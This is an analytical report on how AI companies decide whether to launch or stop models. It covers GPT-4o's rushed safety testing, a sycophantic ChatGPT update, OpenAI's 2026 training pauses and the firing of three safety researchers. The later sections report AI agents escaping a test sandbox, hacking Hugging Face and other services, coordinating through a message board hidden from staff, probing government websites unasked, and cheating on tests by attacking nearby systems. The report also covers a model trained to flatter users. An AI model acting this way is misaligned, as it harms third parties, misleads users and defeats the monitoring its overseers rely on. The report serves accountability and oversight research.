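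Testers' low rank makes the imbalance worse. On one government project in Ren and colleagues' study, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and on another the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns. Frequent reorganisations also hurt staff who have to rely on persuasion, since they lose the colleagues they spent months winning over. The intern at the engagement-driven company, for example, had three bosses in three months.

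Ethics jobs are insecure. Several people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off, some before the study and some after their interviews. A team that expects cuts has good reason to choose projects that please product teams.

### When ethics staff get their way

Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that worked, and the most effective was that the law required the change. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling a change a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Once there is a legal duty, the product team needs the lawyer's consent.

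The second was product quality. An ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered instead to help them make a better product. The third was a crisis. During elections, unrest or bad publicity, ethics staff could impose changes that product teams would normally have refused, and some of these changes lasted.

Some disputes ended in compromise. Before the launch of one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team considered the ability to handle these requests an exciting selling point and kept it, but accepted the ethics team's cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. The bargaining model predicts this kind of partial result when launch is the default.

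None of the three arguments covers a harm that breaks no law, affects few customers and has not reached the newspapers, so ethics staff have little to bargain with in such cases. Some interviewees complained that legal compliance had taken over their team's time, at the expense of work on explaining AI decisions to users. When Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a machine-learning conference, several discussion groups proposed a stronger remedy: giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, the power to veto an AI system without being overruled.

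### How far the interviews can be trusted

The four studies include 94 interviews in total, a small number for an industry of this size. The researchers found many of their interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample might therefore overrepresent people with a grievance or miss those with the most serious stories.

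These accounts come mostly from safety and ethics staff. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large company who worked outside AI ethics and had never consulted the company's fairness team. The director argued that a small team could not audit every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. The point about workload is fair, although the company had faced repeated public criticism for racial bias in its algorithms. Some ethics staff also defended the arrangement. One told Ahlawat and colleagues that product managers should make the final decision because they also had to consider cost and benefits to users.

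Probably few of the interviewees worked at the companies that train the largest models. Rakova and colleagues interviewed people before ChatGPT existed. The companies in Ali and colleagues' study each had about 6,000 employees or more, far more than OpenAI had in 2023. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees worked at social media companies and firms that sell to other businesses. Ren and colleagues' interviewees were all in China, and five were university researchers.

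The studies all found that ethics staff were consulted late and had little authority, and the pattern is believable because the researchers worked in different years and countries. The studies cannot show how common it is, since nobody counted how many launches ethics staff delayed or how many problems product teams quietly fixed when asked.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework for assessing dangerous capabilities. On paper, the framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model if the danger remained above "medium" after safeguards.

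Two months later The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush these tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Its three sources spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the product before the tests began. One of the three sources said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe.

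OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said the company had tested the model extensively, inside and outside OpenAI, and had delayed some audio and visual features for further safety work.

A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave a fuller defence. The team had known that time would be short. In April its representative met company leaders, including Mira Murati, and they agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The testers rehearsed for several weeks and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results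 and advises the leaders, that it would have little time to study them.

The representative thought a week had been enough, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. The two sides therefore agreed on most of the facts, and the critics had also expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected to the precedent, because a company that fits its first major safety review around a party and a launch date may do the same with a more dangerous model.

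Under the fallback plan, an alarming result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, but the launch could still have gone ahead on the same day. This helped the safety team in one respect. Rejecting the new version would have set the product team back much less than cancelling the launch, so leaders had less reason to dismiss a bad result.

The burden of proof still lay with the testers, who had one week to find something alarming. Only a bad result on a test for catastrophic danger counted as a reason to wait, so the testers could not delay the launch by saying they needed more time, even though a rushed test is more likely to miss a fault. Nobody outside the company could require longer testing, because OpenAI's 2023 promise to the White House to test its models was voluntary.

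The former Superalignment researcher William Saunders described a wider habit, saying in a podcast interview that safety work had been "rushed and not very solid" to meet shipping dates. He had left before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark is evidence about earlier work. Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. However, according to a timeline in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. OpenAI had also launched its Deep Research tool that February before publishing the tool's safety report.

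### The flattering update of April 2025

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o again. By then the model was the default in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

The problem came partly from training. Developers train a chatbot by having it write answers, scoring them on several measures, and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded in its review of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had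 limited flattery.

Before launch, staff used four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Weight in the decision | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Could block a launch | Among the best-scoring versions |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Evidence of usefulness | Generally good |
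| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Decisive in practice | Users liked it |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt in conversation | Advisory | Felt slightly off |

None of the formal evaluations before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting it, because it judged the model by users' approval, which had also helped to train the model. A model that had learned to flatter users would therefore do well on the test.

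*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the dispute, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, which staff called HH. He had come from consumer technology companies and had made the share of people who return each day or week an important measure of success. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH and were more likely to come back daily.

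The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected. One member said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in their hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts may be accurate if people discussed the problem on Slack but did not record it as a formal test result. The leaders deserve more blame if they ignored a correct diagnosis than if they ignored a vague unease. Three employees remember a specific Slack channel, which is fairly good evidence that at least some staff had made the diagnosis.

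OpenAI acknowledged that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the evaluations and A/B tests were positive. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Neither account names who made the final decision.

Launching was again the default once the model had passed the safety evaluations, so the experts had to justify a delay. Their evidence was a judgement about how conversations felt, while the product side had numbers. Allison saw the same disadvantage in a 51–49 judgement, and OpenAI's procedure made it worse by giving such judgements no formal weight. Part of the failure fits Model II better than Model III, because OpenAI's routine lacked the right test. But the routine also included the spot checks, which worked.

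### How users succeeded where the testers had failed

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

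The experts and the users had noticed much the same fault, but only the users' complaints changed the decision. This supports the bargaining model's fourth prediction, that visible incidents strengthen the case for stopping. In Allison's Model I, a simpler explanation is that the leaders learned from the complaints. A few testers might have had unusual tastes, but so many complaints showed that the fault was real and widespread. Both explanations probably apply, since the complaints were better evidence and also embarrassing.

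A defender of the original decision could add that the mistake was easy to correct, and that a company able to replace a model in a day may learn more from releasing it than from arguing about it. That argument is reasonable when the worst result is irritation, but much less so when some users are in distress. OpenAI admitted that the update could validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts.

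The withdrawal was also only partial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, which Altman's public remarks implied was also too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors. The product side therefore kept its measured gains, and the safety side got a chatbot that flattered users less but still too much.

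The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and some of the people may already have been unwell. Still, the cases suggest that a chatbot's tone can be a safety matter, so the Model Behavior team's objection should have been treated as one.

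### The changes to launch approval

In its first statement about the update, OpenAI promised better training techniques and more safeguards against flattery. In its longer review of 2 May 2025, it also changed the approval procedure. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems such as deception, invented facts, unreliability and a bad personality could now block a release, as dangerous capabilities already could. Most importantly, it committed to blocking launches on the basis of experts' judgement or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good.

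The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give spot checks more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It also promised to explain the known limitations of small updates, because it had concluded that no launch should be treated as small.

If OpenAI follows these rules, they lower the burden of proof for people who sense a fault they cannot yet measure. But the review does not name anyone who can refuse a launch, or explain what happens if the experts object and the head of the product does not. A rule that experts' concerns may block a release is weaker than a rule that requires their signature, because the first leaves someone else to decide whether a concern is serious enough.

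In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Outside specialists who tested it agreed that it was safer, but some users found it cold. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. A linked memo set a company-wide goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year, although the Model Behavior team had objected to HH partly because it was too eager to keep people talking. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

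## OpenAI's training pauses and cancelled release, July to November 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice paused the training of its most advanced models, restricted its own staff's use of one of them and held back another that it had planned to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. In April 2025, OpenAI had launched a flattering version of ChatGPT despite its testers' doubts. It is harder to find out what changed after that than it was to find out what happened in the 2023 board crisis, because no court has made anyone testify about the 2026 decisions.

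Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. Several involved Astra, a model OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra.

| Start (2026) | What stopped | What continued | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research use of the most capable models wherever they could run code or reach the internet | Research use without those tools | Piece by piece, starting with a limited way to run code |
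| July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products | After two weeks |
| July or August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | 28 August |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Astra work that met them | Piece by piece; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
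| Early September | Most customers' access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities | General release of GPT-6 Astra | Selected testers first, with wider access for defenders to follow |
| 25 September | Training and internal use of the most advanced models | Products already on sale | By 23 October |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later versions | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead |

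### How OpenAI decides to stop a model

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it applied to GPT-4o, in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

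Each field has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI can release it. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had.

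The action channel for a release has five steps.

1. Staff test the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. Staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.
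4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The written default for a dangerous model is to wait, which should help the safety team, but the advisory group cannot enforce it. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group. Under the framework's explicit terms, the group has no power to "filibuster" and should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Only the board can overrule a chief executive who wants to go ahead, and the last OpenAI directors to confront Sam Altman lost within days.

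The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. A product team could use this exception to argue against almost any long pause. OpenAI did not cite it in its announcements about Astra.

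### The Hugging Face breach and the first pause

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, escaped from an isolated environment during a test. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the models had chosen it as a likely source of material for completing the test. Forlini reported that the models also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff said the agents had been cooperating for months before the attack, leaving notes for one another on a message board that employees did not know about.

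OpenAI's fullest account of its response is *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The company immediately stopped research staff from running its most capable models with code or internet tools, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it again. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, while engineers strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring.

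The security work affected research staff most. OpenAI wrote that it had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", while work on customer products went on. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI introduced a new rule along with the monitoring, and it may outlast the pauses. If the system detects a probable breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that ethics staff faced in the interview studies, and nobody has to persuade the chief executive before a training run or test is paused. However, the rule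 covers only activity that the monitors flag, and some of the people who must apply it work for the team whose run would stop.

### Astra and the "Critical" rating

On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing internal tests from the previous few days and experts' assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach.

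Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns before. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release, so the government does not seem to have ordered the delay. However, OpenAI knew officials had taken a close interest in such models since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April.

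Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on how one reads the promise. On a lenient reading, it applied only once OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, the top danger rating, and not while OpenAI thought it might be. By the time OpenAI decided this, on 1 September, it had already written new security requirements, and the halt was to last only until those were written. On a stricter reading, a company that cannot rule out the top rating should act as if it applied, and continuing some of the training under tighter controls does not count as a halt.

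OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the document. The leaders who had the final say over Astra were therefore writing the standard while applying it.

When OpenAI moved work paused under the August restrictions into its new secure environments, it put safety and alignment research first. By contrast, OpenAI's leaders had routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips, though the scarce resource this time was a secure place to run experiments rather than chips in general.

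The first pause fits the bargaining model's fourth prediction, that visible incidents strengthen the case for stopping. The Astra restrictions followed private test results, which OpenAI acted on within a day. However, those results arrived only weeks after the breach had shown everyone at the company what a model with hacking skills could do. It is impossible to know whether the same results would have stopped any work if the breach had not happened.

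### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and in the same announcement said it would release the model soon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the test results behind the decision. When people or programs tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach, giving models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

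These large improvements give OpenAI a reasonable case for releasing the model. But the company designed the tests, ran them and judged the results itself, and it based the second test on an accident that had already happened. A model can pass such a test and still misbehave in situations the test didn't recreate.

OpenAI began the release within days but reserved the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). The restriction had a commercial cost because, according to Fortune, OpenAI saw sales of AI for defending computer systems as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic.

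Allison's Model II, in which organisations follow their routines, explains the limited release at least as well as Model III, the bargaining model. Model III predicts this kind of partial release when a safety faction and a product faction compromise. But the Preparedness Framework already lists restricting access to trusted users as a standard safeguard, so staff following the written procedure could have reached the same result without bargaining.

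### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents searching US government websites had done things nobody had asked them to do. Hours later it paused the training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the incidents did not appear to have exposed any non-public information, but that OpenAI was worried enough to warn the agencies involved.

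Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different cause. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Both causes may have contributed, but OpenAI's fix fits the Reuters account better. Before restarting, OpenAI cut off internet access for the training of its most advanced models. This would stop another model from getting online during training, but would do little about agents whose job is to search public websites.

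OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. It did not say who would judge whether the safeguards were good enough. On 23 October, four weeks after the pause, it announced that training had resumed. Staff could use the most advanced models internally again, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline training environments and set its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

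On Monday 28 September, three days into the second pause, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so because its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI called this a delay, but it amounted to a cancellation, because the next version of Astra that customers received was GPT-6.2, in November.

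Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is one of the main things customers want from an agent because it gets more work finished, but it also makes the agent more likely to look for ways around restrictions. The product and safety teams would therefore have been judging the same trait, and could easily have disagreed about how much of it was acceptable.

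The Associated Press report is the best evidence from this period that staff changed a launch by raising concerns internally. OpenAI may have been keeping its May 2025 promise to let experts' judgement block a release. But the report does not identify the researchers or say how many there were, whom they told, or whether anyone argued against them. Some of the researchers may have worked on training models rather than on a safety team.

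### Who made the decisions

OpenAI has not said who made any of these decisions. Under the framework, Altman or someone he appoints makes the final decision on a release. Altman defended the August pause in public, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained it to reporters, and Jain spoke about GPT-6.1 Astra. Any of them may have been speaking for a decision someone else made, and a company has an obvious reason to let its head of safety announce a delay.

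| Decision | Who had formal authority | What is publicly known about who decided |
|---|---|---|
| First training pause | The chief executive | OpenAI announced it; Pachocki briefed reporters |
| Astra restrictions | The advisory group on the rating, the chief executive on the response | OpenAI cited tests and experts, but named nobody |
| Limited release of GPT-6 Astra | The chief executive, after the group's recommendation | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
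| Second training pause | The chief executive | OpenAI issued a statement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The chief executive, after the group's recommendation | Researchers raised concerns; Jain explained the decision |

When OpenAI announced Astra's release, it wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The Safety Advisory Group must apply that test, so it had probably reviewed the model. The group's recommendation is not public, and there is no public sign that the board's Safety and Security Committee reversed or forced a decision. The first training pause was a response to a security breach. The ordinary release procedure is not well suited to a breach, although the framework allows the group to review an urgent danger quickly.

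No public account documents opposition from product teams to any of these stops. They may have objected in private, agreed, or not been asked. The public evidence therefore doesn't support describing the pauses as a victory of the safety faction over the product faction.

The safety and product factions may have had little to fight about. Suppose each week of delay hurts the product faction equally, and another breach would hurt it as much as 30 weeks of delay. If resuming at once carries a 20 per cent chance of a breach, the expected harm to the product faction equals 6 weeks of delay. If a two-week pause cuts that chance to 5 per cent, the expected harm falls to 3.5 weeks, made up of 2 for the pause and 1.5 for the remaining risk. The product faction would then choose the pause even if the company had no safety team.

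The two sides might still disagree about how long a pause should last. If two more weeks would cut the chance of a breach from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, the product faction would save 0.9 and lose 2, so it would want to restart. A safety faction that also counted the harm to other companies might want to wait. Any evidence of a dispute would therefore most likely be in how OpenAI chose restart dates such as 28 August and 23 October, and it has published the least about those choices.

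### Why stopping won

Safety staff had some new advantages in 2026. They could help to stop a training run under the 30-minute rule, their work had priority in the secure environments, and Axios reported that OpenAI was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason. Other evidence suggests that their position had not improved much. The company's July reorganisation had put its safety teams under a research leader. In October, with the second pause still in force, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute that partly concerned their contact with the outside evaluator METR. The safety team most plausibly influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since researchers are known to have spoken up about it. The July pause is the easiest to explain without the team's influence, because the failure of the test environment was obvious to everyone.

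Existing and proposed laws gave OpenAI reasons to be careful. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company checks whether it must report safety incidents under California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's rules. In the EU, a serious incident may also require it to revise its published assessment of a model. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a press report on the congressman's website, reported in August that lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A voluntary pause could weaken the case for such a law.

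However, these are mostly duties to assess and report incidents, not to stop training. President Donald Trump also opposed a slowdown, telling reporters in the week of the second pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. Fear of regulation probably explains OpenAI's openness about its incidents better than it explains a four-week halt.

Public pressure fits the timing of the second pause and the withheld release, but it explains the first pause less well. OpenAI announced the second pause on the day it disclosed the incidents on government websites, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump at the White House. Many AI employees had also signed the letter on pacing AI development. A company that paused only to impress the public would have announced the first pause at once, whereas OpenAI described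 it in August, after the two weeks were over. The announcement was also unflattering; the website SmarterX called it one of the clearest public admissions that AI companies were struggling to control their models.

There is little evidence that OpenAI paused training because it was short of chips. A company with too few chips could in principle stop training a new model to serve paying customers, and present this commercial choice as a safety measure. But OpenAI has not said that it moved chips from training to products, and its new monitoring increased its need for computing power. The second pause also took the most advanced models away from OpenAI's own staff, many of whom would have been using them to write code.

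Altman may simply have changed his mind. In August he wrote that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". By late September he had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown and was warning that companies lacked adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. Since he or his appointee had the final say, he must at least have accepted each decision. Krasner would expect the chief's own view to matter more in such a case than any bargain among subordinates.

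His view may not have been new. He had accepted in 2024 that safety work might delay releases, though the company then gave its testers little reason to believe it. Earlier safety warnings had mostly concerned what a model might one day do. By 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and the chief executive had to answer for it, so he would have had much stronger reasons to stop even if his beliefs had not changed.

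The breach and the later escape, together with a chief executive willing to act on them, therefore best explain the two training pauses. The framework seems to have mattered more for the Astra restrictions, because without it OpenAI would have had no rating to worry about. Researchers' objections probably mattered most for GPT-6.1 Astra. In each case, managers could also see that carrying on might damage OpenAI itself within weeks, an advantage the Superalignment team never had when it argued its case.

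### Were the pauses too short or too convenient?

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and OpenAI was pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". It also called the industry's preferred word, "pacing", anodyne. Anthropic paused some of its own training two weeks later, as Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported. The criticism of OpenAI's first pause is still reasonable, because the company kept training smaller models and selling its products, and it began releasing Astra about a month after it first suspected that the model was Critical.

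Outsiders also lacked the information to judge whether two weeks had been enough. Forlini pointed out that by 18 August OpenAI had still not published a full technical account of the Hugging Face breach, including what it had asked the agents to do. She wrote that without those details it was difficult to say whether the new security measures were adequate. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring". If he is right, OpenAI spent part of the first pause installing protections it should have had already.

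Events in September strengthened the case that the first pause was too short. In August OpenAI had described new network controls, designed so that one compromised system would not give a model unauthorised access to the internet. In September a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI then kept its most advanced training offline for four weeks and built new environments, which suggests that the earlier repairs had been incomplete. OpenAI could reply that it was still introducing the controls, that the access was limited, and that no pause can remove every error.

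The accusation that OpenAI's caution was convenient is harder to prove. The first pause took nothing away from customers, and OpenAI could cite it as evidence of responsibility when it released Astra two weeks later. Limiting access to Astra's hacking abilities also let the company offer them to selected partners while its safeguards were still being tested in wider use. The second pause was much less convenient because it halted training for twice as long and took away internal tools. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual conference opened, so developers there would hear about a model they could not use.

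David Robinson made a more basic criticism during the second pause, when he published a complaint about the rush from one launch to the next. A company can stop for a month and still return to a schedule that leaves testers too little time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the third Astra model OpenAI had prepared for release since September, reached customers within weeks of the restart.

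## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, autumn 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the same week that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking openly about safety or working closely with outside evaluators.

### The three researchers and METR

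Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026). Korbak was the technical contact for the outside evaluators. Balesni also worked on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models do. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. By the researchers' account, she coined "pacing", the term that the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* later adopted for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

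METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI asked it to independently audit the breach, and let staff from METR and Redwood Research, another research group, examine internal records. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that their findings, published in late August, revealed more about the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. The evaluators called the investigation brief. METR could not order OpenAI to fix anything or stop a training run, so its influence depended on what OpenAI let it see and publish.

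### Two accounts of the dismissals

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on Thursday 1 October. Both sides place them in that week, but neither has given the exact day. The Journal reported that the case involved sharing confidential information with an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI told reporters that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

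The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported. OpenAI responded publicly the next day, writing that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company also gave reporters a memo that an unnamed research leader had shared internally on 7 October.

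| Subject | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations of its rules on sensitive information | A pretext for removing people who put safety first |
| Work with outside evaluators | The mishandling went beyond this work | Korbak was doing his job, and Balesni never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Speaking out | It does not dismiss people for raising concerns | Colleagues are now afraid to speak |
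| Future of outside evaluation | It remains committed to it | It may use the dismissals to end its work with METR or limit auditors' access |

The researchers each said they were given a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only explanation he got was the way he had communicated with METR. Nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni wrote that on his exit call OpenAI complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers stated in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

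Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she later asked the IT department to remove her access but it never did. Her account explains why she could open the inbox, but it doesn't establish whether she read anything there after the recruiting ended, which would be a serious matter in most companies.

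In their letter, the three also denied having told The Information about worries that Astra would be hard to monitor. On 1 September the publication had run an article about a secret technique behind Astra and the security concerns it raised.

OpenAI's statements about METR are hard to reconcile. It did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune, but it told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. That wording implies that some of the mishandling involved such a group, which fits the Journal's first report and what Korbak and Balesni say they heard. Contact with outside evaluators was therefore probably part of the case against at least two of the three researchers.

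### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has not published the information it says the researchers mishandled. It has not said who received it, which rules the researchers broke, whether anyone was harmed, or who decided to dismiss them instead of giving them a warning. METR, which might know what Korbak told its staff, declined to comment to NPR. None of the three researchers accepted NPR's interview requests.

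OpenAI may have good reasons for its public silence. Employers rarely publish evidence against former staff, partly because they may be sued, and describing a leaked secret would spread it further. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI also would not tell him which conversation was at fault. He already knew what he had told METR, so secrecy does not explain why the company withheld this from him.

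### Why contact with outsiders matters

A safety team inside a company usually controls neither a product launch nor what the public hears about it. Its managers can shelve a worrying result, and few people will learn that it existed. An outside evaluator who has seen the same records can confirm and publish the result, and customers or lawmakers can then ask about it. An evaluator can therefore help a safety team gain the outside allies that, in Bendor and Hammond's view, force a chief to bargain.

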